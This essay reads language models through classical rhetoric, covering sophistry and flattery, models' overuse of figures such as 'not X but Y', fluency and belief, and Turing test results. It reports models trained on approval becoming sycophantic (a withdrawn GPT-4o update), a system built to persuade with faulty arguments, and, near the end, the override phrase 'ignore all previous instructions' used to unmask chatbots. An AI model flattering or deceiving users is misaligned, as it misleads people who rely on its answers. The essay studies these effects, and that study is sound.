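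People still chose the true answer more often, as Aristotle expected, but only because they leaned towards it before hearing any argument. That fits his remark that people have a natural instinct for what is true, but it isn't evidence that the truth was easier to argue. However, he was thinking mainly of trials and assemblies, where someone speaks for the other side, while the people in the quiz heard only Claude.

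### Cicero and Quintilian

Roman writers were less willing to separate the skill from the person. Cicero, a statesman and advocate, began *On Invention* by claiming that wisdom without eloquence does little good for a state, while eloquence without wisdom generally does great harm (1.1). In *On the Orator* he blamed Socrates for splitting the two, so that different teachers taught people to think and to speak (3.60–61). He wanted an orator to have a wide education, and one speaker in the dialogue called fine words without knowledge an empty noise (1.51).

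Quintilian, who taught rhetoric in Rome in the first century AD, defined the orator as a good man skilled in speaking (*The Orator's Education*, 12.1.1). His reasons were partly practical, since he thought an insincere speaker gives himself away by stumbling when his words disagree with his thoughts (12.1.29). But he allowed a good man to hide the truth from a judge in some cases (12.1.36), so requiring the orator to be good restrains his purposes more than it guarantees that each statement is true.

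### Who the sophists were

Plato had reasons to dislike the sophists. He came from an aristocratic family and distrusted the democracy in which public speaking flourished, and an Athenian court had condemned Socrates to death. Historians therefore disagree about how far to trust his account of them.

*Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* (Clark and Bringsjord, 2024) defends the traditional view of the sophists but also describes the opposition to it, which draws on Hegel and the historian George Grote. Michael Gagarin argued in 2001 that persuasion was only one aim of the sophists' speeches, and not the most important. Clark and Bringsjord answer that one aim is enough for their purposes. They also cite the sophist Protagoras, who credits his fame to his skill in verbal combat, but he says this in a dialogue by Plato, so it is poor evidence that Plato was fair to the sophists.

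In one of his own surviving speeches, Gorgias describes speech as almost irresistible, but in another, an innocent man on trial for treason worries that words cannot make the truth plain to his judges. People who call a language model a sophist today mean the sophist Plato portrayed, whether or not the historical sophists resembled him.

### The case that models are sophists

In Time, the philosopher Carissa Véliz compared language models to the sophists, whom she called the bullshitters of their day. She took the word from Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is typically persuasive but made without concern for the truth. She contrasted ChatGPT, which presented wrong guesses as confidently as facts, with Socrates, who was wise because he knew the limits of his knowledge. Véliz thought such systems were persuasive by design because they imitate patterns in an enormous amount of text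 and are then trained through RLHF to produce what people like.

Some of her evidence is out of date. She wrote about a version of ChatGPT that could not browse the web and almost never answered "I don't know", but current models can look things up and sometimes admit ignorance. Her point about RLHF has lasted better, because developers still use human preferences in training.

Clark and Bringsjord define sophistry more narrowly. A sophist tries to persuade an audience with an argument that he knows is invalid or has a false premise, or that he knows could well be faulty in one of these ways. They give this example:

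1. If milder punishments deter crime, the state should not use capital punishment.
2. Milder punishments do not deter crime.
3. Therefore, the state should use capital punishment.

The conclusion does not follow, because there may be other reasons against capital punishment. People who already favour it may not notice.

They also describe the lying machine, a 2010 AI system built to argue this way. It keeps its model of the world separate from its model of what its audience believes. It works out what the audience should conclude from a set of statements, then uses a psychological theory of reasoning to predict what they will conclude. It can then choose a faulty argument that is likely to persuade them. The machine meets the condition in the *Phaedrus* that a skilled deceiver must know the truth.

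No one designs a chatbot with two such sets of beliefs. A chatbot that gave the parent false reassurance would be a sophist under this definition only if it knew, in some sense, that the argument might be bad. Even the prosecutors trained by Wei and colleagues fit the definition only partly, since they recognised some of their inventions as false but accepted others as true.

### The case against

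Plato's cook never has to cure anyone, but developers train models heavily on mathematics and code, where a program checks the answer and charm doesn't help. In *Rhetoric and Generative AI*, Markus Gottschling lists other ways to reduce false statements, including retrieving documents, working through intermediate steps, checking answers after the model has written them, and RLHF. Véliz, however, considers RLHF a source of the problem. Both can be right, because raters reward accuracy when they can recognise it and other qualities when they can't.

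This objection is strongest where answers are easy to check, but Plato thought rhetoric had little power there anyway. Socrates says that everyone means the same thing by "iron" but people disagree about "justice", and that rhetoric has its greatest effect when it concerns words like "justice" (263a–b). Programs can check a sum but not a view about justice, so training on answers that programs can check has the least effect on the subjects that worried Plato most.

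The distinction between belief and knowledge does not depend on whether a speaker uses facts, so it also answers the reply that models persuade largely by giving information, while flattery works through pleasure. Someone who hears 37 claims in 15 minutes and checks none of them gains only beliefs, even if every claim is true. The participants in the contest with expert persuaders could hardly tell whose claims were false. Socrates' remark that no one can teach a crowd about justice in a short time applies to them fairly well, although they could at least ask questions.

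A model also has no case of its own to win. A sophist wanted fees, and his pupils wanted to win lawsuits. If, as Aristotle held, a sophist is defined by his purpose, a model without purposes cannot be one, however well it argues. If the purpose belongs to a company that instructs the model to sell something, the better Athenian parallel is Lysias, whose work Socrates criticises in the *Phaedrus*. Lysias wrote speeches for other people to deliver in court, and needed no stake in the outcome himself. Neither parallel fits the parent's question, because no client has asked the model to reassure the parent.

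### Imitation and abundance

Plato treated technique without knowledge as a defect, but for centuries teachers of rhetoric built their courses around technique. Students practised *imitatio*, adapting the work of good writers, and learned *topoi*, general lines of argument that fit many subjects. Isocrates, a rival of Plato's, and Quintilian both thought a speaker needed such practice, along with natural talent and a sense of the occasion. Gottschling sees language models as intensifying this tradition of teaching technique.

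The tradition also valued *copia*, or abundance. In a textbook of 1512, Erasmus illustrated abundance of words with 195 versions of a Latin sentence that means "Your letter pleased me greatly". The second half of the book covered abundance of things to say, such as themes, stories and arguments. Models can produce both, but having more things to say seems to matter more for persuasion, since the number of claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of words did.

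In the thirteenth century, Ramon Llull devised a set of rotating discs that combined religious and logical terms into arguments. Descartes complained that Llull's method helped people talk without judgement about things they did not know, and taught them nothing new. People now make much the same complaint about text from language models. It applies less well to a model that has found a new proof, because in that case recombination did produce knowledge.

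Erasmus expected his students to choose the version that suited the occasion. In Gottschling's view, the user should now make that choice, acting as a critical editor. With best-of-N, though, a reward model chooses among the responses before the user sees any of them.

Users may also be poor editors outside their own fields. In training courses at Tübingen, Gottschling observed that people noticed a chatbot's serious errors on subjects they knew, then went back to trusting it on subjects they didn't. These observations are weaker evidence than an experiment, but they fit Socrates' claim that a speaker without knowledge persuades only the ignorant. The contest with expert persuaders suggests a less absolute version of that claim, since AI was also more persuasive than humans among people who knew more about the issue, though by a smaller margin.

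### Flattery and approval

Plato's account of flattery comes closest to describing how a model is trained on approval. Socrates describes flattery as imitating real arts by guesswork, without knowledge of them, and using pleasure as bait (464c–d). An algorithm that trains a model on ratings also uses no theory of medicine or of readers. It makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever the reason for their scores. If raters reward reassurance, the model will learn to reassure, as GPT-4o did after an update that OpenAI later withdrew.

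Raters can be in a similar position to children, because even a competent adult with too little time may have to judge an answer by how it sounds. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, and many evaluators accepted wrong answers.

The comparison fails because the cook and the doctor are different people with different aims, while a single reward can favour both accuracy and pleasantness. The same training can therefore make a model more accurate on questions that raters can check and only more pleasing on the rest. It can also produce answers that are both warm and correct, like Gorgias's appeals to his brother's patients. Plato's scheme has no separate category for a doctor with a good bedside manner, although his argument doesn't rule one out.

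### Character without a person

Aristotle's account of ethos seems at first to suit a chatbot well. He wanted trust to come from what a speaker says, not from what people already thought of him (1356a). He also thought character counts most where certainty is impossible and opinions differ, as they do on many of the questions people bring to chatbots for advice.

But an Athenian speaker who displayed goodwill was a particular man. His hearers might know his family, remember his last speech or take him to court. A chatbot can display the same goodwill when there is no one behind the words who feels it. In *Metacognitive Text Organization*, Erhardt (2025) offers one way round this problem by arguing that the agency of models lies at the level of the text. He counts models as semiotic agents, or users of signs, because they process and produce organised signs that allow further responses, and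 he argues separately that they are rhetorical agents too. That may explain how a chatbot can take a speaker's place in a conversation, but it does not settle whether the parent should treat the kindness in an answer as a reason to believe it.

Writing is the nearest ancient parallel to a chatbot. Socrates says that written words seem intelligent but always give the same answer when questioned, and that they need their author to defend them (275). A chatbot does answer questions, so this complaint no longer applies in its original form. The parent can ask what else the cough might be, and may get a better answer the second time. But that answer comes from the same model, and no author takes responsibility for the original answer.

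Quintilian expected a dishonest speaker to stumble, but a model can write as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right, so his practical argument fails here as well. His other idea, that good speech should come from good character, has a modern counterpart in Anthropic's attempt to train Claude to be honest and caring. It is hard to judge from a single pleasant answer whether the training has worked. That would require seeing how the model behaves in many situations, including some where honesty loses it approval.

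### The audience in training and the audience in use

An orator in court speaks to the people who will judge him, but a chatbot answers its user in ways that earlier raters, or a reward model, rated highly. Those ways of answering may not suit the user.

Roman schools had a milder form of this problem. Students practised on invented cases in front of teachers and classmates. The elder Seneca records the orator Votienus Montanus complaining that people who prepare such speeches write to please rather than to win, and then struggle in a real court. A chatbot's developers may never learn what happened to the baby, whereas a struggling advocate would at least find out that he had lost his case.

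Aristotle argued that citizens in an assembly guard against irrelevant appeals because they are deciding matters that affect them (1354b–1355a). Jurors decide other people's affairs and listen for their own satisfaction, so they are easier to win over. Paid raters resemble the jurors, since they judge answers to other people's questions. If he is right, someone asking about his own child should be harder to win over than a rater.

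The GPT-4o update is some evidence against this. Part of its reward came from users rating answers to their own questions, and the model still became too agreeable. People with a personal stake have a strong reason to want the truth, but they may also badly want a particular answer, like the parent who needs to know whether his son is ill and hopes to hear that it is only a cold.

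## Which rhetorical figures do models overuse, and why?

Ancient rhetoric also included a catalogue of figures, which are set patterns of wording that speakers use for effect. Language models seem to use some of these patterns much more than people do, and others less. Most of the evidence concerns three figures:

- A tricolon is a group of three parallel items, as in "Keep him warm, keep him fed and keep him calm."
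- An erotema is a rhetorical question, which makes a point without asking for an answer, as in "What parent wouldn't worry about a cough?"
- Epanorthosis, or *correctio* in Latin, is self-correction, in which a speaker replaces one description with another. Chatbots often do this by denying the first description, as in "This is not a cold. It is a warning."

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) traces how ancient writers treated self-correction. Quintilian observed that a speaker who pretends to reconsider what he has just said seems unprepared, so a judge is less likely to suspect calculation (9.2.59–60). Cicero used the figure to replace a weak statement with a stronger one when he accused the senator Catiline of conspiracy: "Yet this man lives. Lives? Nay, he even comes into the Senate."

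Cicero corrected something he had said, but in a typical modern example from Boggia, "We do not sell products. We build experiences", the speaker rejects a description that nobody has offered.

### Counting the figures

In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 225 argumentative texts in English. Experts wrote 75 and other people wrote 75, all before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Four models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) wrote the other 75, on questions taken from the experts' topics.

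| Average | Human experts | Other people | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricolons per text | 3.73 | 4.87 | 7.13 |
| Rhetorical questions per text | 5.55 | 5.11 | 2.28 |
| Explicit self-corrections per text | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Performed hesitancy per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Form-meaning divergence | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.017 |

The model texts were also a little longer, averaging 105 sentences compared with 93 for the experts. The models used about 1.7 times as many tricolons per sentence as the experts.

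Performed hesitancy is wording that sounds uncertain without identifying what is uncertain or why, such as "this is a deeply complex question". Bakhshi distinguishes it from genuine markers of uncertainty, such as "may" or "some studies suggest". Performed hesitancy was twice as frequent in the models' writing as in human writing.

Form-meaning divergence is Bakhshi's attempt to measure how far the force of a text's wording exceeds the support for its claims:

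divergence = (figures per sentence × performed hesitancy per sentence) / (1 + genuine markers per sentence)

A text with 0.2 figures, 0.1 instances of performed hesitancy and 0.25 genuine markers per sentence scores 0.02 / 1.25, or 0.016.

The formula multiplies figures by performed hesitancy, so a text with no performed hesitancy scores zero, however overblown it is. Bakhshi's own example of an overblown claim, which begins "Without question" and ends with "consequences that are nothing short of profound", would score zero on its own. Genuine uncertainty has little influence on the score, since doubling its markers from 0.25 to 0.5 per sentence lowers the score by only a sixth. Judging by the group averages, the models scored higher almost entirely because of performed hesitancy, and their overall density of figures was about the same as the experts'.

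The counts are also limited because a language model labelled the texts, and Bakhshi did not formally test its labels against human coders' labels. He also generated every model text from the same template, which told the model to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty". Bakhshi thinks the last instruction reduced performed hesitancy, but a model could just as easily respond by adding humble-sounding phrases. The same instruction may also explain why 24% of the model texts left their question open at the end, compared with 2.7% of the experts' texts. The instruction to take a clear position might also discourage rhetorical questions.

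### Self-correction by genre

Bakhshi's low count of self-corrections is compatible with the common complaint that chatbots constantly write "not X but Y", because he counted only explicit revisions such as "or rather". Models may seldom revise their own claims but often use "not X but Y" to reject claims that no one has made.

Boggia counted the negative forms, including "not X but Y", "not only X but Y" and "Not X. Y". He compared human writing in seven genres with English texts that Claude models of three sizes wrote from prompts that did not mention any figure.

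| Genre | Human writers (per 10,000 words) | Claude models (per 10,000 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Informal answers to questions | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Only the differences in oratory (p = 0.03) and informal answers (p = 0.05) reached the usual threshold for significance. Neither remains significant after correction for multiple tests, since a simple correction for seven comparisons requires a p-value below about 0.007. The model sample for oratory was also small, at 17 passages of a few hundred words. The human speeches came from speakers such as Jefferson and Lincoln, so part of the gap could reflect how the style of speeches has changed.

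The program that counted the figure also made mistakes. Boggia checked an Italian version by hand and found that 82% of the cases it flagged in model text were real corrections, but only 17% of those in human text. He did not check the English version, but if its error rates were the same, the gap in oratory would widen to about 27 for models against 3 for humans, and the gap in informal answers would nearly disappear (1.1 against 1.4). So the evidence that models overuse the figure in oratory is stronger than the evidence that they underuse it in informal answers.

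### Fitness to the occasion

With the seven genres weighted equally, the Claude models used the figure only about 1.3 times as often as people did. But Boggia describes models using it in the wrong places, a problem that an overall count would mostly miss. Cicero called fitness to the subject and occasion *decorum*. In Boggia's example, an emphatic correction may suit a keynote speech but grate in a hospital discharge summary.

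Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, tested more directly whether a figure fits its context, using the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"). For each use, they asked whether the context had raised X as a possibility and whether rejecting it told the reader anything new. "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" passes both tests if the user has just said that a faster CPU didn't help. It fails if nothing has suggested the CPU as the cause, or if the answer has already ruled it out.

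Five commercial models used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as a set of human texts. Of the models' 307 uses, 1.3% were defective, for example because they contradicted the facts, and 52.8% were correct but unneeded. Only a third of the human uses were unneeded, but there were just 33 of them. AI systems initially labelled both sets. When two people with training in linguistics independently labelled 100 of the cases, they agreed on the main category 77% of the time.

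Even a justified figure can become tiresome when repeated often. If the model that used the construction least had a typical mix of needed and unneeded corrections, it would have produced nearly twice as many needed ones as the human writers, plus the unneeded ones.

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found that the phrase "rather than" was seven times as common in natural language processing papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. Two of the researchers judged 1,000 uses without knowing which papers they came from. One found 11.5% of the uses in a random sample from 2026 annoying and the other found 8.3% annoying, but almost none of the uses from 2019 annoyed either of them.

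The 2026 papers average eight uses each. If each use has an 11.5% chance of annoying a reader, a paper with eight has a 1 − 0.885⁸ = 62% chance of containing at least one annoying use. Many papers have fewer than eight, so the estimate across all the 2026 papers was about half. Both readers had expected the newer papers to annoy them more, and they seldom agreed on which uses were annoying. But for both, the annoying uses tended to present the rejected alternative less favourably than the acceptable ones did.

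### Grammar, vocabulary and argument

Models also fail to adapt to the occasion in ways that classical rhetoric has no name for. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave models about 500 words from each of thousands of human texts, from academic articles to television scripts. They asked the models to write the next 500 words in the same style, then compared the results with what the human author had written next.

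GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. One of its sentences contained two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It also used 2.1 times as many nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development" or "robustness"). Both features pack a lot of information into a sentence. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's texts, including genres where readers would hardly expect it. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Is it human or is it AI*, Reinhart explains that people adapt their writing to the situation, while models "write a certain way".

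The gap was larger for instruction-tuned models than for base models. Llama 3 base models used most grammatical features at close to human rates, but their instruction-tuned versions did not. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones. The task was to continue a text, which is what base models learn to do, so it may have favoured them.

Differences in style don't show whether a model argues well. *Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate* (Wu, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) compared how well students and a GPT-4 model, called GPT-4o in the results, prepared evidence for a debate. A debater takes a source, marks its key points, selects a passage to read aloud and writes a one-line summary called a tag. The researchers gave the model the source texts students had used for 30 pieces of evidence, then scored both versions for ethos, pathos and logos.

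The students and the model did not differ significantly on ethos, measured by the quality of their sources, or on pathos. The students scored significantly higher on logos. They used cause-and-effect reasoning in 97% of their evidence, compared with 37% for the model, which used established facts more often (47% against 20%). The similar ethos scores were almost inevitable because both sides had the same sources. The difference in reasoning may partly reflect length, since the model's passages for reading aloud averaged only 24 words and the students' averaged 67. The sample covers a single debate topic and an early model, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models reason.

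### What causes the overuse?

Boggia suggests two main causes for the overuse of self-correction: web text full of advertising and motivational posts, and raters who prefer emphatic answers. He adds a lesser one, which is that a model generates text one token at a time and cannot delete what it has written. He did not compare models before and after tuning, but other researchers have done so for several features of style:

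| Feature | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Participial clauses and nominalisations | Llama 3, base and tuned | Tuned models much further from human style |
| Words such as "nuanced" | Llama 3.2, base and tuned | Far more common after tuning |
| "Not X, but Y" in Mandarin | Five families of open models, base and tuned | Small increases, mostly to below the human rate |
| "Rather than" in English | Tülu 3 at three stages of post-training | No consistent increase |

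None of these researchers made the comparison for tricolons or rhetorical questions, so explanations of those two remain conjecture.

Promotional web text cannot fully explain why models overuse "not X, but Y". If it did, base models should overuse the figure too, since they learn directly from the web. But Reinhart and colleagues found base models close to human style, and most of the open models that Peng and colleagues tested used the figure less than people did. Pretraining still supplies the pattern that later training can amplify.

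Generating one token at a time is an even weaker explanation of the gap between base and tuned models, because both kinds work that way. Zamaraeva and colleagues also had models write research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, then revise their papers after a critical review. GPT-5.6-sol used "rather than" more often after revising. GPT-6-sol used it less but added more phrases of the form "X, not Y".

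The best evidence on rater preference concerns single words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 scientific abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's continuations and 51.4 times in the tuned model's. Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, where AI companies often hire raters. In each trial, participants chose between two abstracts on the same subject, one of which contained more of the words that tuning had made more common. After careless participants were excluded, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices favoured the abstract with more of those words.

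That preference is real but very small. In the reinforcement learning formula, it corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. At β = 4, the stronger setting in the earlier example about assertive answers, that gap would raise the odds of the favoured version by about 47%, whereas "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common. Raters' preference for some words might be much stronger than the average, or much of the increase might come from the example answers that the model imitated. The two versions of Llama differ in both kinds of training, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of each kind.

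Peng and colleagues tested whether the models that developers use in place of human judges favour self-correction. Three of five reward models scored "not X, but Y" above "Y, not X" in 68% to 77% of the cases where the correction was unneeded, excluding ties. Two language models acting as judges also tended to choose answers with the correction over ones that simply stated Y, about as strongly when the correction was unneeded as when it was needed. One judge chose a sentence about Lionel Messi because it "reads smoothly and passionately", despite describing it as "slightly odd logically". Training on such judgements would reward the figure without teaching a model when to use it.

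The evidence from training data is less clear. In two public sets of preference data, the chosen answers contained the Mandarin construction more often than the rejected ones, but the difference largely disappeared once Peng and colleagues adjusted for length and the share of Chinese text. Zamaraeva and colleagues report that raters and open reward models favour "rather than" in English. Yet the phrase did not become more common in Tülu 3 during preference training.

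Training on human preferences does not always produce the habit. OpenAI trained GPT-4o that way too, but when the model wrote papers from 2019 abstracts, it used "rather than" about as rarely as the original papers did. GPT-5.6-sol used it about 15 times as often as the originals. The explanation probably lies in how companies have trained their more recent models, which outsiders cannot examine.

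Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that the figure spreads because raters compare single answers. One correction can seem careful, and raters don't have to read dozens of them. The team also found that instructing models to be honest made "rather than" more common. A phrase like "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism" does sound scrupulous. Quintilian likewise thought that a show of reconsidering made a speaker seem less calculating.

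### Reducing the figure

A simple instruction can considerably reduce models' use of "not X but Y". Boggia had the Claude models write speeches, advertisements and arguments in Italian, with and without an extra line telling them to write affirmatively and avoid that construction. With the line, the rate fell from 39.6 to 10.9 per 10,000 words in speeches and from 56.9 to 17.2 in arguments, close to his estimates of the human rates (about 14 and 12). The fall in advertisements, from 32.3 to 16.8, could have been due to chance.

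He also trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that attach to a model without changing the original ones. For the first, he used preference optimisation on 570 pairs of emphatic and plain texts, and the figure became slightly more common. He trained the second to imitate the plain versions in 797 pairs, and it reduced the figure's rate in the open model Qwen2.5-7B from 75.4 to 1.7.

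That is far below the human rate, so Boggia tried applying the adapter at partial strength:

| Adapter strength | Speeches (per 10,000 words) | Advertisements (per 10,000 words) | Arguments (per 10,000 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| Full | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 |

These results come from only two prompts per genre, and Boggia did not measure whether the adapter changed the meaning of the texts. At an adapter strength of 0.75, arguments used the figure at the human rate, but it had disappeared from speeches, where audiences are most likely to welcome it. A developer could choose a different strength for each genre, but a model could still match the human rate while dropping useful corrections and keeping unneeded ones.

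## Why do readers take fluent text for knowledge?

Phrasing can make a sentence seem truer. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000) that people judged unfamiliar rhyming sayings, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", to be more accurate than versions that meant the same but did not rhyme ("alcohol unmasks"). Antimetabole, a figure that repeats words in reverse order, seems to have a similar effect. In three of four experiments, readers found lines like "Success is getting what you want. Happiness is wanting what you get" more accurate than versions that broke the pattern.

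Psychologists usually explain such results by processing fluency, which is how easily a reader takes something in. People are more likely to accept a statement as true when it is easy to process, and Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, adds that they also find easy things more beautiful, even when the ease comes from something irrelevant. Processing fluency describes the reader's experience rather than the text itself. Fluent text is usually easy to process, but a garbled sentence also becomes easy to process by the tenth reading.

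### Which findings replicated

The best-supported finding is that people rate statements as truer when they have seen them before. In a typical experiment, people read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then rate the truth of a second set that mixes those statements with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repeated statements scored 0.37 standard deviations higher for truth than new ones, after a correction for signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would be rated truer than a new one about 60% of the time. The effect persists when people have an incentive to be accurate, and even when they know relevant facts, though it is unreliable for extremely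 implausible statements.

Besides making a statement easier to read, repetition may strengthen the links between its ideas in memory, and readers might trust it because it fits with what they remember. To isolate the effect of ease, Reber and Schwarz (1999) varied how hard statements were to read without repeating them. They showed statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that stood out more or less clearly from the background. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, people judged the hard-to-read statements true at about the rate expected by chance and the easy ones more often, whether or not the statements were true.

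The finding that people judge statements truer when they are shown in high contrast has not held up well. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online experiments in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer. When they combined their data with the published studies, the effect of contrast looked less robust than psychologists had thought. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* also describes the evidence on contrast as mixed, but the evidence on repetition as very robust.

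The evidence that concrete wording makes statements seem truer is even weaker. *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* (Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, 2019) reports two replications of an experiment that compared concrete sentences, such as "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson", with more abstract ones, such as "The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens". Both examples are false, since Lessing wrote the play. In the original experiment, 46 people judged the concrete versions truer by 0.48 standard deviations. The replications, each with more than 200 people, found differences of 0.08 and 0.11, neither statistically distinguishable from zero.

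The evidence that easy reading alone makes people believe a statement is therefore weaker than its fame suggests. Readers may still believe a chatbot's smooth prose for other reasons, for instance because it repeats things they have often heard or seems to come from someone who knows the subject.

### Long words and clever writers

Readers also judge writers by their prose. In a poll of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted using complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, tested whether this works.

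He took personal statements from applicants for graduate study in English and replaced nouns, verbs and adjectives with their longest synonyms in a thesaurus. Students then decided whether to admit each applicant and rated how sure they were, which together gave a score from −7 to 7. The original statements averaged 0.67, compared with −0.17 when a third of the eligible words were replaced and −2.1 when all of them were.

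Replacing short words with long ones by rule may simply produce bad writing, so Oppenheimer also replaced long words with shorter ones in a sociology dissertation abstract. Readers' ratings of the author's intelligence rose from 4.26 to 4.80 out of 7. In another experiment, he kept the words the same but printed the text in a hard-to-read font, and the rating fell from 4.50 to 4.04.

These results all point in the same direction, but each is statistically fragile. The first experiment's test statistic, F(2, 70) = 2.46, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, although the paper reports it as below 0.05. The comparison of fonts reaches the usual 0.05 threshold only in a one-sided test, and the comparison of dissertation abstracts is almost exactly at that threshold. The samples ranged from 27 to 85 students at one selective university, who may have been unusually good at judging the content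 behind long words.

Another of the experiments suggests that a writer's reputation matters more than his prose. Each student read one of two translations of a paragraph by Descartes, and half of them were told who had written it. The simpler translation raised their rating of the author's intelligence by about 0.8 points, while Descartes's name raised it by about 1.7.

Readers who mark down long words also ignore some information about the writer. Oppenheimer cites earlier work by Pennebaker and King, who found that students who used more long words in their assignments tended to have higher SAT scores and exam grades.

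### When the cue is reasonable

Trusting statements that are easy to process can be a sensible strategy. Reber and Unkelbach (2010) argue in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* that it gives better results than chance as long as most of the statements people encounter are true. True statements are then more likely to be familiar, and familiar statements are easier to process.

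Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person has already met 35% of the true statements about a subject and 15% of the false ones, and that familiar statements feel easy 80% of the time and unfamiliar ones 40% of the time. True statements will then feel easy in 54% of cases (0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.4) and false ones in 46%. If she faces equal numbers of each, believes those that feel easy and rejects the rest, she will be right 54% of the time. That is only four percentage points better than chance, but Reber and Unkelbach require only that the cue beat chance.

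Good prose can be a stronger cue to knowledge than ease of reading alone, at least when a person wrote it. A clear, well-ordered explanation of infant coughs takes effort, and someone who knows nothing about coughs will struggle to write one. Suppose 60% of people who know the subject would write a polished answer, but only 20% of those who don't know it would. A reader who was initially 50% sure that the writer knew the subject should be 75% sure after reading a polished answer, since 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

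Suppose that a language model writes a polished answer 98% of the time, whether or not it has the facts right. The same calculation gives 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.98), or 50%, so the polish should not change the reader's mind. The reader may have other grounds for trusting the model, such as its record on similar questions. In the study of medical replies by Shekar and colleagues, people found a model's inaccurate answers as easy to understand as its accurate ones, which is roughly the situation in this example.

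People can learn to associate ease of reading with falsehood. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which participants first saw true statements in faint print and false statements in clear print. Afterwards, they judged new statements truer when they were hard to read, and they judged repeated statements less true. But the participants had been shown which of the first statements were true, while chatbot users often never find out whether what they read is true.

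### From ELIZA to the Turing test

People saw understanding in computer-generated text long before computers could write well. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that could play the part of a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what a person typed and used fixed rules to form a reply from them, often a question. Some people confided in it as though it understood them, which troubled Weizenbaum. Researchers now call the tendency to see human qualities in a simple program the "ELIZA effect".

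Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 that a machine's conversation could be a test of its intelligence. In his test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to seem human, and then decides which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a site that recruits paid participants. Each game lasted up to five minutes, and the interrogator talked to both witnesses at once on a split screen. This is how often interrogators picked the machine as the human:

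| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine that people could not tell from a human would score about 50%. GPT-4.5 with a persona scored significantly higher in both groups, so interrogators found it more convincing than the real people it competed with. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama did not reliably pass. Both scored significantly below 50% among the undergraduates, though not among the Prolific workers.

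The persona was a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old. The model was instructed to leave out full stops and apostrophes, keep most replies under five words, use some slang, and not pretend to know much about the world. GPT-4.5's win rate therefore doubled when it wrote less polished prose and showed less knowledge. By 2025, many people seem to have taken good prose as a sign that a machine wrote it.

Interrogators paid most attention to how witnesses talked. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their most common reasons for their verdicts were linguistic style (27%) and conversational flow (23%). One of the reasons that best predicted a correct verdict was that a witness did not know something an AI would have known. Some interrogators judged ELIZA human because they thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, so those votes were not signs of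 the ELIZA effect.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a machine is, and measures intelligence only indirectly. They also argue that surface tricks cannot fully explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than an actual person in the same game. Both points are fair. The persona changed only GPT-4.5's instructions, not its underlying ability, so the difference between 36% and 73% came from how it presented itself. But keeping up a character while a stranger asks unpredictable questions takes some skill with language. Giving the persona to GPT-4o or a much weaker model would have shown how much skill, but the main experiment didn't do this.

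Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted how well interrogators did. It helped to say something strange to see how the witness would react, or to type a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few people tried either.

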